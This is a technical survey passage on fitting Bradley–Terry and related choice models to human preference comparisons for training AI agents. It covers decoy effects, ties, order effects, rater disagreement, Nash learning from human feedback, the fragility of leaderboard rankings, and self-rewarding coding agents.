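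Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, demonstrate this with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. If the only options are red and blue, blue wins three votes to two. With green included, each colour's total number of wins in all the pairwise votes is:

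| | Against red | Against green | Against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

When the developer compares all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks options by total wins, as the Borda count voting method does. Red therefore comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. If the five people chose directly from all three colours, they would still split two to three between red and blue, so Luce's ratio for those two colours would not change.

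The researchers simulated this with 2,048 artificial comparisons and a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the comparisons, then trained the language model to maximise the reward model's output. The language model almost always answered blue when there were two colours and almost always answered red when there were three.

They then trained the language model to approximate a *maximal lottery*, the unbeaten mixture that Zhang and colleagues also aim for. The model chose blue almost every time, with or without green. Maximal lotteries are also unaffected by clones, as Lanctot and colleagues note, but they still choose at random when preferences form a cycle.

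It is debatable whether blue is the better answer. Red is nobody's last choice, while two of the five people like blue least. An agent that reads the code first might similarly be acceptable to everyone without being the majority's favourite. But a developer should decide deliberately whether to prefer the majority's favourite or the option everyone accepts, rather than let that depend on which other options happened to be in the data.

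### Remedies and their costs

Asking raters to compare steps in pairs is the simplest protection against duplicates, but it requires more reading. Comparing four steps in all six pairs means reading twelve descriptions instead of four. Drawing pairs at random from the agent's proposals also wastes effort. If 80% of proposals are edits and the rest are questions, 64% of random pairs compare two edits and only 32% compare an edit with a question. A developer should instead decide how many pairs of each kind to collect.

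The developer could also remove duplicates before showing a list, but would have to define "duplicate" by more than similar wording. Two edits can differ by one character and behave differently, while two questions can share few words and mean the same thing. For code, the developer could treat edits as duplicates if they give the same results on a broad set of tests. But if near copies are removed, the list can't show which version of an edit people prefer, so the developer has to ask about those versions separately.

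A *nested* choice model keeps the whole list and groups similar options. The strength of a group $g$ is

$$W_g=\Big(\sum_{j\in g} v_j^{1/\lambda}\Big)^{\lambda}$$

and raters choose between groups in proportion to $W_g$. If $\lambda=1$, this is Luce's axiom. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, additional copies stop adding strength to the group. Suppose an edit has strength 0.6 and a question 0.4. Three identical edits together get 82% of the choices if $\lambda=1$, 72% if $\lambda=0.5$, and 60% as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The developer has to define the groups and needs lists of different lengths to estimate $\lambda$.

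A *mixed* choice model averages Luce's formula over several types of rater. With two types, one that strongly prefers edits and one that strongly prefers questions, the mixture reproduces the 20, 20, 20 and 40 percent split without grouping the steps. Estimating the types requires more data, and the developer then has to decide how to combine their preferences into one reward. Neither mixed nor nested models can reproduce the attraction effect, because both satisfy regularity (for nested models, when $\lambda$ is between zero and one).

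That takes a model whose scores depend on the other options. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018), in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, propose adding an average of pairwise terms to each option's own score:

$$U(x)=U_0(x)+\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{y\neq x}U_1(x,y)$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $U_1(x,y)$ measures how much the presence of $y$ helps $x$. In the paper's example, option a scores 0.6 and option b scores 0.5 when the third option is c. When the third option is d, a scores 0.4 and b scores 0.55, so their order reverses.

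Computing all the pairwise terms takes time proportional to the square of the list's length. A faster version by Pfannschmidt and colleagues summarises the whole list once and scores each option against that summary. Either model could learn to predict what raters choose when a decoy is present, but an agent probably shouldn't act on a preference that exists only because of a decoy. A developer might therefore use such a model mainly to measure how much decoys change raters' choices.

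### Asking about the same pair with and without a third option

Rajput and colleagues tested Luce's axiom directly on Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. The tasks were classification problems, such as matching a bank customer's message to the right type of request. The researchers compared the odds of the correct label against the strongest wrong one before and after adding a third label. They tried every order of the options and repeated identical calls to measure random variation.

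Every kind of added option changed the odds. Even an unrelated label that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically changed them by a factor of about 1.2, only slightly more than the variation between repeated calls. Lists of 255 options typically changed the odds by a factor of more than two. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from it, which is the opposite of an attraction effect.

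The most informative addition was a paraphrase of the wrong label. The correct label's probability fell only from 66% to 64%, while Luce's axiom predicted a fall to about 49%. But the paraphrase got only a third of the probability it shared with the original wrong label. The model seems to have treated them as partial substitutes, which a nested model with an intermediate $\lambda$ could describe.

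Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label made the scores almost independent of the list. But choosing the highest-scoring label was then correct 8.7 percentage points less often than choosing from the list. A judge that sees the alternatives may therefore choose better, but a developer can't safely compare its probabilities across lists.

The same design works with human raters, if the developer randomly assigns them to the shorter or longer list and shuffles the order. Suppose 60% choose an edit over a question when those are the only options, and the developer then adds another edit. The result might look like one of these:

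| | Original edit | Added edit | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's axiom holds, and the edits are equally good | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| The added edit is a duplicate | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| The added edit is worse and acts as a decoy | 68% | 2% | 30% |

Detecting the effect of duplicates takes fairly few raters. In the example with three edits and a question, the original edit's share of the choices between it and the question falls from 60% to 33%. An 80% chance of detecting that drop requires about 54 raters for the pair and 90 for the list of four. The same chance of detecting an attraction effect that raises the target's share from 50% to 60% would require about 390 raters for each list.

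## Recording who judged, in what order and in what situation

A rater's choice between two steps can also depend on which step came first, who is judging, when, and what state the project is in. A basic Bradley–Terry fit treats every comparison of A and B as the same event, regardless of these circumstances. A developer can add terms for them, but only if someone recorded them.

### Which option came first

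Sports statisticians face a similar problem because teams win more often at home. They add a term $\eta$ to the home team's score:

$$P(\text{home team wins})=\sigma(\eta+s_{\text{home}}-s_{\text{away}})$$

In *Dynamic Bradley–Terry modelling of sports tournaments*, Cattelan, Varin and Firth (2013) fitted this model to the 1,230 basketball games of the 2009–2010 NBA regular season. They estimated $\eta$ at 0.49, which means the home team wins 62% of games between equal teams.

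For raters, being shown first is like playing at home. Suppose raters choose reading the code (A) over editing it (B) 70% of the time when they see A first, and 50% of the time when they see A second. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0, so

$$s_A-s_B+\eta=0.85 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_A-s_B-\eta=0$$

Both $\eta$ and the difference in scores come out at 0.42. Without the order effect, raters would choose A 60% of the time.

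Shuffling the order and averaging the results can replace the extra term only when the order effect is small. The average of 70% and 50% is also 60%, but if A won 95% of the time when shown first and 27% when shown second, the average would be 61%, while the corrected preference would be 73%. If the interface always puts the agent's preferred step first, it is impossible to tell from the data whether raters like that step or just pick whatever comes first.

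A single constant may not be enough to describe the order effect. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) proposes a model for chess in which order can matter more between stronger players. For raters, the effect might grow with the length of the runs. A developer could check this by estimating $\eta$ separately for short and long runs.

Fang and colleagues describe a general model that includes home advantage as a special case. Each option gets a list of features $x$ that apply only in that comparison, and the model learns a weight for each feature, collected in $v$:

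$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\big(s_A-s_B+(x_A-x_B)\cdot v\big)$$

Any feature with the same value for both options cancels out, so adding the rater's tiredness as a feature on its own changes no prediction. If tired raters tend to pick the shorter run, the developer has to multiply tiredness by each run's length and use the product as the feature.

### Ties and forced choices

Sometimes a rater has no preference. Two classic extensions of Bradley–Terry handle this by treating "no preference" as an answer between "A" and "B" on an ordered scale (Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*).

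Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, adds a threshold $\delta$. A rater reports a tie when the two options seem closer than the threshold:

$$P(A)=\sigma(s_A-s_B-\delta), \qquad P(B)=\sigma(s_B-s_A-\delta)$$

Ties take up the remaining probability. Davidson's model, from 1970, keeps the Bradley–Terry odds between A and B and makes ties most likely when the options are equally good:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=e^{s_A-s_B}, \qquad P(\text{tie})=\nu\sqrt{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

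Here $\nu$ measures how readily raters report ties. If 45% of raters choose A, 30% choose B and 25% have no preference, A leads by 0.41 points in Davidson's model and by 0.32 in Rao and Kupper's. Discarding the ties and fitting Bradley–Terry to the rest also gives 0.41. Discarding ties is therefore harmless if Davidson's model is right, but it exaggerates the difference if Rao and Kupper's is.

A tie threshold is also easy to combine with an order term. Cattelan and colleagues used both for Italian football, and their estimates imply that a match between equal teams ends in a home win 50% of the time, a draw 29% and an away win 21%. Some raters may report ties more readily than others, so a developer can let the threshold vary by rater. *TODO* presents a training method for language models based on a version of Bradley–Terry with ties.

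Forcing a choice hides how many people have no preference. Cattelan's review includes a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared universities where they might spend a semester abroad:

| | Prefer Milan | No preference | Prefer the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan or St. Gallen | 135 | 28 | 140 |
| Milan or Barcelona | 104 | 67 | 132 |

If the survey had forced a choice and the undecided students had split evenly, Milan would have received 49% against St. Gallen and 45% against Barcelona. Both results are close to even, but more than twice as many students were indifferent in the second comparison. This difference matters for an agent. If most users are indifferent between two steps, the agent can take the one that uses fewer resources, but if users hold firm and opposite views, it may need to find out what its own user wants.

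An even split between A and B could mean that every rater's choice varies at random, that half the raters always want A and half always want B, or that everyone is indifferent and guesses. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. Letting raters answer "no preference" shows how many are indifferent. To distinguish the other two cases, the developer has to ask the same rater more than once.

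### Changes over time

Teams get better or worse during a season, so some sports models let scores change. In Cattelan and colleagues' model, a team's strength at home is a weighted average of its past home results:

$$a_{\text{new}}=\lambda\,\beta\, r+(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{old}}$$

In basketball, $r$ is 1 if the team won its previous home game and 0 if it lost. The number $\beta$ converts results into strength, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly old results lose influence. Strength in away games has its own average. A simpler method, which Cattelan's review reports for tennis, gives old matches less weight.

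Raters' standards may change over time, even when the agent's step they are judging stays the same. Suppose 70% of raters in January prefer that the agent make an edit immediately rather than ask a question first, but only 40% do in March, after several edits have gone wrong. With equally many comparisons from each month, a model that ignores dates predicts 55%, which is wrong for both months. If the model instead halves each judgment's weight every month, its estimate for March is 46%.

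A rater who becomes stricter about everything will give lower marks out of ten but still pick the same step from each pair, because the same deduction from both scores cancels out. Comparisons are affected when raters change how much they value one quality relative to another. A developer can detect this by including the same few pairs in every batch.

Giving recent judgments more weight assumes that they are the best guide to what people want. If raters get careless late in a long session, their last judgments in it are the worst, so it helps to record each judgment's position in the session as well as its date.

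### The situation in which the agent acts

Deleting a file is fine if the agent created it as a temporary copy, but not if it is the user's only copy. A scalar reward model scores a step together with the situation, so it can learn this distinction, but only if its input includes which kind of copy the file is.

Suppose raters can see whether a file has a backup, but the reward model doesn't get this information. In the 80% of cases with a backup, 90% of raters prefer deleting the file to leaving it. In the other cases, only 5% do. However much data of this kind the reward model is trained on, its best prediction in every case is that 73% of raters prefer deletion, so it scores deletion higher even where nearly all raters oppose it.

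A reward model that does receive this information can make the same mistake if it trained on too few files without a backup. To find out which problem it has, the developer can take one situation, change only whether a backup exists, and compare the model's inputs and scores. If the input stays the same, the developer has to add the missing information. If the input changes but the model still favours deletion, it generalises badly, and more comparisons with and without backups should help. (Even then, its scores only rank steps within one situation.)

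Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, also titled *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*, try to learn such dependence from fewer comparisons. In their example, a kitchen robot should keep away from a hot stove but can pass freely over a cold one. The person values safety equally in both cases, and the heat only changes how much distance matters. The researchers therefore split the reward for a situation $s$ into two parts:

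$$r(s)=\sum_i \theta_i\,\phi_i'\big(\phi_i(s),s\big)$$

Here $\phi_i(s)$ is a plain feature, such as the distance to the stove. The *calibrated feature* $\phi_i'$ adjusts it to the situation, and $\theta_i$ is the weight the person gives it. People teach the robot each calibrated feature by comparing two situations and saying in which one the robot respects that feature better, or that there is no difference. Ordinary preference comparisons then determine the weights.

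In simulations with a robot arm, this method matched the accuracy of earlier methods with a tenth as many preference comparisons. With only five to ten comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate. All methods first received the same number of other questions, 100 or 300, to learn their features. But the simulations favoured this method, because the simulated people's rewards had exactly the form it assumes. Its lead shrank when all three features depended on the situation, and it sometimes failed to learn that a feature was irrelevant, for example when the stove was off.

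The researchers also asked 12 people to teach the robot their preferences about carrying a sharp utensil near a person. Their ratings of the result levelled off between 50 and 100 questions per feature. Six participants wanted roughly the same behaviour, and the other six described five different variants.

For a coding agent, one feature could be how well it protects the user's work. Raters would then say whether deleting a temporary file or deleting uncommitted code protects that work better. The method works only if the developer can name the relevant features in advance.

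### Raters who want different things

Suppose three equally large groups of raters each have a consistent ranking of a coding agent's options:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask the user | Read the code | Edit the code |
| 2 | Read the code | Edit the code | Ask the user |
| 3 | Edit the code | Ask the user | Read the code |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer asking to reading, groups 1 and 2 prefer reading to editing, and groups 2 and 3 prefer editing to asking. Two thirds of raters therefore hold each of these preferences, which together form a cycle, although no individual has circular preferences. As with the earlier 60% cycle, Bradley–Terry gives all three steps equal scores.

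A model with extra scales could reproduce the two-thirds majorities, but it would not show that every rater has a clear favourite. If the developer records who made each choice, a separate set of scores for each group fits well.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the date or the criterion the rater applied. The paper proves that with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit averages over hidden context by Borda count, so it ranks options by their share of wins.

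A Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. In the researchers' example, a chatbot advises students about university, and most of its users come from wealthy families. They would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers each wealthy user's benefit by 1 point and raises each poorer user's by 20. If 80% of users are wealthy, mentioning it raises the average benefit by 3.2 points but loses 80% of comparisons.

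No learning method can reliably solve this from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons with hidden context don't always determine which option has the highest average benefit. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context gives every option's value the same pattern of random variation, but the grant breaks this condition because it matters far more to some users than to others. Giving strong preferences more weight isn't always better, though, since it could let a small group with extreme views decide what the agent does.

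Differences between raters also make the result depend on which options the developer compares, as it did when additivity failed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes two equally common types of people who judge three responses. The second response has the highest average value, and it ranks first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses. If the third response's share rises to 4%, the first response overtakes the second. Comparisons between the first two are almost even, so a small change in the third's share is enough to reverse their order.

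### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each option. In one version, the model gives option $A$ a mean $\mu_A$ and a spread $\sigma_A$, and predicts

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

This is Thurstone's general law with uncorrelated fluctuations. A large spread suggests that something missing from the input affects how people value the option.

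They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which chatbot response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. When they trained on one criterion at a time, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they combined the data without labelling the criterion, the figure fell to 53%, so the method detected that information was missing.

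The spread of scores can also be used to make a system more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. When the researchers ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each range, the best version favored the harmful answer only 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the average score instead raised the harmful share to 30% or more, so the improvement came from using the low scores. An agent that chose steps by their low scores would avoid those that some raters strongly dislike.

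Repeated judgments measure lasting disagreement more directly. Saravanan and colleagues show that it equals twice the gap between two rates:

$$\tau=2\,(D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}})$$

$D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two raters disagree about a pair, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater, asked twice about the same pair, gives different answers. If $D_{\text{different}}$ is 50% and $D_{\text{same}}$ is 10%, $\tau$ is 0.8, close to its maximum of 1. If every rater is guessing, both rates are 50% and $\tau$ is zero.

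The formula assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. Raters who remember their first answer will repeat it, which makes disagreement look more lasting than it is. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 single judgments per question, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with a "no preference" option. Few developers could collect this much data for every pair, but they could do it for a few important ones.

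Another approach is to estimate how reliable each rater is. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) assumes that every pair has one true answer and that each rater reports the opposite at their own error rate. This helps if some raters are careless. But someone who consistently wants something different from the majority will also appear unreliable, and the model will discount their real preference as error.

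### What pair choices reveal about types of rater

Could a developer discover types of rater without recording who they are? Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that one pair choice from each rater is not enough in general, even with infinitely many raters. Suppose half the raters have exactly the opposite preferences of the other half. If one type favours A over B by $z$ points, the other favours B by $z$ points, and the overall share choosing A is

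$$\tfrac12\sigma(z)+\tfrac12\sigma(-z)=\tfrac12$$

The value of $z$ makes no difference, so passionate disagreement and complete indifference produce the same data.

Choices among three options can distinguish raters who disagree with each other from raters who are indifferent. Suppose half the raters give asking, reading and editing scores of 3, 0 and −3, and the other half give them −3, 0 and 3. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, as it would if all the raters were indifferent. But when raters choose from all three options, only 5% pick reading, compared with a third of indifferent raters.

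Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 result from economics to explain that one choice among three options per rater is enough in principle to recover the whole distribution of preferences. This requires scores that are weighted sums of known features, enough variety in those features, and options assigned independently of the rater's type. It also assumes that Luce's axiom holds for each rater, so near-duplicate options could distort the model's estimates.

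The practical gains are smaller. In one experiment, each simulated user had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made a single choice. The method predicted the opposite types' preferences correctly 52% and 55% of the time when users chose between two options, and 58% of the time for both types when they chose among three. Models trained on much more data, with the users' types known, reached 76% and 77%.

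Another way around the problem is to have each rater judge many varied pairs and estimate that person's preferences directly, but the number of pairs has to grow with the number of features in the reward model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if there are only two types and each follows Bradley–Terry, pair choices identify them except in rare special cases. One such case is two equally common types with exactly opposite preferences, and populations close to this would probably need a lot of data.

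Even a little information about who judged helps. Shirali and colleagues developed a correction that requires only a record of which two judgments came from the same person. A developer can provide this by giving each rater an anonymous number, without sorting people into types beforehand.

### Learning a policy that no other policy beats

Another option is to give up on scores. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced, trains a model that reads two responses together and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The aim is then to find a policy $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent $\pi'$:

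$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\text{ beats }\pi')$$

No other policy beats this one more than half the time. In game theory, it is a Nash equilibrium, the same idea as the unbeaten mixtures in earlier sections. During training, the language model and an opponent each write a response, and the model's reward is the predicted chance that its response wins. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the model that training started from.

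With the three groups of raters above, the equilibrium is to ask, read and edit a third of the time each. Any fixed choice would lose to some alternative two thirds of the time. Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects people's diversity better than a single response does. The mixture also changes smoothly as the groups grow or shrink, whereas the response that a scalar reward model scores highest can change abruptly. The predicted preference between two responses also depends less on which other responses were in the training data.

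But the method doesn't score each response separately. Comparing many candidate steps therefore takes far more predictions, and a developer can't set a minimum score below which the agent must stop and ask for help.

The method also does not recover hidden context. In the grant example, a policy that never mentions the grant beats every alternative because 80% of users prefer it. With the three groups of raters, a random choice gives each user their favourite step only a third of the time, while an agent that knew the user's group could provide it every time.

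### What to record for each comparison

- Both options in full, and the situation as the agent saw it. Anything that only the rater could see, such as whether a backup existed, needs a separate note.
- The order or position of the options on the screen.
- The answer, including "no preference". It is useful to distinguish "equally good" from "both unacceptable" and "can't tell".
- An anonymous number for the rater, and any background likely to matter, such as experience with the programming language. For a model judge, record the model's version and the prompt.
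- The date, the position in the session and the time taken.
- The exact question and instructions, including the criterion the rater was supposed to apply.
- How the developer chose the two options, and any others the rater saw alongside them.
- Whether the rater had judged the same pair before, with a link to the earlier answer.

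## Deciding whether the misfit matters

A developer who tests Bradley–Terry carefully will probably find that it gets some preferences wrong, but that alone isn't a reason to replace it. In professional tennis, for example, Bradley–Terry predicted matches slightly better than a model that allowed for cycles. The harm from the errors depends on how the developer uses the scores.

### When only the order counts

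Suppose a coding agent proposes three steps and the system runs the one the reward model scores highest. If the true scores are 3, 1 and 0 but the reward model outputs 30, 2 and 1, its predicted probabilities are badly wrong, yet the system still runs the best step.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the published version of their 2024 paper, build their case on this point. They ask only for *order consistency*. If $r$ is the true score and $\hat r$ the learned one, then for any two items $a$ and $b$

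$$\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)>0$$

Both differences must have the same sign, so the learned scores rank every pair correctly.

Bradley–Terry can rank items correctly even if raters don't follow its curve. Sun and colleagues assume only that raters pick the better item more reliably the further apart the two items are. Under that assumption, Bradley–Terry gets the order right if the developer compares all pairs equally often. The better of two items does at least as well against every third item and wins most comparisons between the two, so it has more wins in total, and Bradley–Terry ranks items by total wins.

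But the argument still assumes one true scale. It doesn't cover cycles, which no scalar score can represent (*Mind the Gap*, 2026), or the earlier example of asking, reading and editing, where Bradley–Terry ranked reading first although a majority preferred asking to each alternative. Order consistency is therefore a reason to accept a wrong curve only when a single scale fits the preferences.

Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee for models trained on noisy choices, but it requires very reliable raters. For example, if a model agrees with 99.5% of choices, the share of pairs it ranks correctly is at least 70% minus the share on which raters pick the better item less than about 97% of the time. Choices between agent steps are probably seldom that clear.

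### Scoring each item with a classifier

If only the order of the items matters, a simpler method may work. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two training examples, labelling the winner 1 and the loser 0. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from one item and its prompt, and the log-odds of its prediction serve as the score. Because the classifier doesn't need pairs as input, a developer can use almost any standard one, including decision trees.

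The classifier estimates an item's chance of beating a typical opponent. In the first example, the Bradley–Terry scores for reading the code, editing it and running every test are 1, 0 and −1. If the three steps meet equally often, they win 81%, 50% and 19% of their comparisons, so the classifier's scores are 1.4, 0 and −1.4. The order is the same, but the gaps are 1.4 instead of 1. The order can also go wrong if some steps face stronger opponents than others, because the classifier, unlike Bradley–Terry, doesn't correct for this.

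Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two sets of chatbot prompts. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true scores and used them to generate preference labels, with errors at a controlled rate. Each newly trained reward model then picked the response it scored highest out of 500. The classifiers generally picked better responses than Bradley–Terry, and their performance fell less as wrong labels became more common. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

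The simulated raters' choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, apart from the scale of the scores. The experiments therefore show that a developer can pick good responses without the formula, but they don't show how either method performs when the formula is wrong. They also tested only the selection of responses, because training a language model for every setup would have cost too much.

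### Why training needs more than the order

An agent can rarely choose an outcome directly. It chooses an approach, which may turn out well or badly. Suppose a cautious approach always produces a decent run, while a bold one produces an excellent run half the time and a poor run the other half. Two reward models might score them like this:

| | Poor run | Decent run | Excellent run | Cautious average | Bold average |
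|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Second model | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Both models rank the runs the same way. But reinforcement learning raises the average score, so the agent becomes bold if trained on the first model and cautious if trained on the second.

The size of the scores matters too, because developers usually penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two responses start out equally likely and $\beta=1$, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response 73% of their combined probability, and a two-point lead gives it 88%.

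### A correct score that conflicts with preference

Even a perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry score can lead training away from what people prefer. Munos and colleagues give an example with three options scored 0, log 2 (0.69) and log 9 (2.20), which could be a bad edit, a question to the user and a good edit. The Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly, so raters prefer the good edit to the bad one 90% of the time and to the question 82% of the time, and they prefer the question to the bad edit 67% of the time.

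An agent that could always make the good edit should do so. But suppose it can't tell good edits from bad ones and makes two bad edits for every good one. Editing then has an average score of 2.20/3 = 0.73, which is higher than the question's 0.69. Yet the chance that raters prefer the question to one of the agent's edits is

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{2}{11}=\tfrac{50}{99}\approx 50.5\%$$

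An agent that maximises the score will therefore edit, while one that maximises the chance of winning will ask. Munos and colleagues impose the two-to-one ratio as a constraint, but a strong penalty for leaving the starting model could have much the same effect.

The conflict is tiny here but can be larger. If the good edit scores log 1000 and the question log 9, editing still has the higher average (2.3 against 2.2), but raters prefer the question 60% of the time. This happens because a very good edit can win only one comparison, however high its score, but that score can make up for several bad edits in the average.

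It isn't obvious which objective is better. If a good edit saves the user days of work, the gamble may be worthwhile. But Bradley–Terry scores don't measure how much people gain from an option, as in the earlier grant example. Nearly everyone will choose the version without a typo, even though the typo hardly matters. Goodness-of-fit tests can't settle this, because the formula fits perfectly in the example.

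### What a misfitting score still measures

Munos and colleagues prove that even when the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, scores fitted to unlimited pairs from one pool of responses correctly predict each response's average chance of winning against that pool. In the example of asking, reading and editing, 55% of raters prefer asking to reading and 55% prefer asking to editing. Bradley–Terry predicts 39% and 71%, which also average 55%.

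But the scores still change with the mix of responses in the pool. This is a particular problem in training, because the agent gradually changes which steps it proposes, and scores that were adequate for its early proposals may mislead it later.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) instead defines the target scores as those whose differences come closest to the log-odds of all pairs, with every pair weighted equally. The target then doesn't depend on how often each pair was sampled, but the order in the example is still wrong because reading still comes first.

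### Rankings that depend on a few votes

A developer may also use comparisons to rank whole agents, perhaps to decide which version to release. Such a ranking can be fragile even with a lot of data. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of comparisons whose removal would swap first and second place.

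| Data | Comparisons removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Men's professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, the leaders were two versions of GPT-4. In the two removed votes, one of them lost to the chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these strongly affect the scores because the fitted model gives them a low probability.

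These are worst cases, and removing two random votes would almost certainly change nothing. The leaders' scores were also close, so choosing the wrong leader might do little harm. The result does not show that Bradley–Terry is wrong, because a correct model can also produce near-ties. MT-bench was more robust, perhaps because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters. Rankings from model judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those from people.

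A developer can run the same check on about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a laptop. The check estimates each vote's influence, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores. Because of the refit, any reversal it finds is real, but it can miss others.

More data doesn't help if comparisons measure the wrong thing. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of three robot control policies on a task that allows partial credit. The first earns full credit 30% of the time and the second 70% of the time, and both earn nothing otherwise. The third always earns 80% or 90% of the credit, and its average of 85% is the highest. But the second beats the third in 70% of comparisons, so Bradley–Terry ranks the second policy highest however much data there is.

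Badithela and colleagues conclude that developers who can measure performance directly should rank by those measurements. They also found that Bradley–Terry ranked one policy for real robots fourth out of 15 after only eight comparisons. Their own method limits the chance of making any ranking error (to 10% in most of their experiments) and leaves policies unranked when the evidence is too weak.

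### A coding agent that compares its own failures

Developers often train coding agents by giving each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The agent tries each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts with higher rewards than the others. If every attempt fails, the agent learns nothing, even if it found the bug in one attempt and never opened the right file in another.

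Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, address this with a method called Behavioral Self-Rewarding:

1. The agent attempts a task eight times, and the tests separate the passes from the failures.
2. The agent's own language model compares pairs of failed attempts. It sees their actions and a correct fix, which the agent didn't have. It picks the attempt that made more useful progress and labels the preference slight, clear or strong.
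3. A Bradley–Terry fit gives each failed attempt a score. A strong preference counts as three wins, and a penalty on large scores keeps the score of an unbeaten attempt finite.
4. The system standardises the scores, sets those near the average to zero, and rescales the rest into rewards between −0.15 and 0.15.

Passing attempts still earn 1, so a failed attempt can never earn more than a successful one. The method can also compare successful attempts, but doing so didn't improve the results.

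This design avoids several of the problems with Bradley–Terry. It never compares scores between tasks, so offsets between them don't matter. It scores whole runs rather than adding up steps. It has no separate reward model that must generalise to new runs, and the same judge makes every comparison for a task, using the same criteria. The tests limit the damage if the scores are wrong.

The scoring method still assumes that progress can be measured on one scale, although the judge weighs several qualities, including evidence gathering and sensible edits. If three attempts form a cycle of equally strong preferences, their scores are equal and they earn no extra reward, which is harmless. But if one preference in the cycle is strong and the other two are slight, one attempt receives the full +0.15 and another the full −0.15, even though the judgments contradict each other.

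The rescaling also discards the size of differences. When there are only two failed attempts, the preferred one always gets +0.15 and the other −0.15, whether the preference was slight or strong. Randomising the order in which the judge sees two attempts distributes any order effect randomly between them, but doesn't remove it from individual comparisons.

Wu and colleagues trained agents based on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, a family of open models. They tested the agents on two sets of real software issues and one set of command-line tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved after training with tests alone and with the added rewards.

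| | 14B, 270 steps | 14B, 400 steps | 32B, 270 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 31.0% → 33.2% | 32.1% → 34.7% | 34.4% → 35.5% |
| SWE-bench-Live Lite | 7.1% → 8.7% | 6.3% → 8.1% | 7.7% → 8.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 7.1% → 7.9% | 6.7% → 8.2% | 4.9% → 5.6% |

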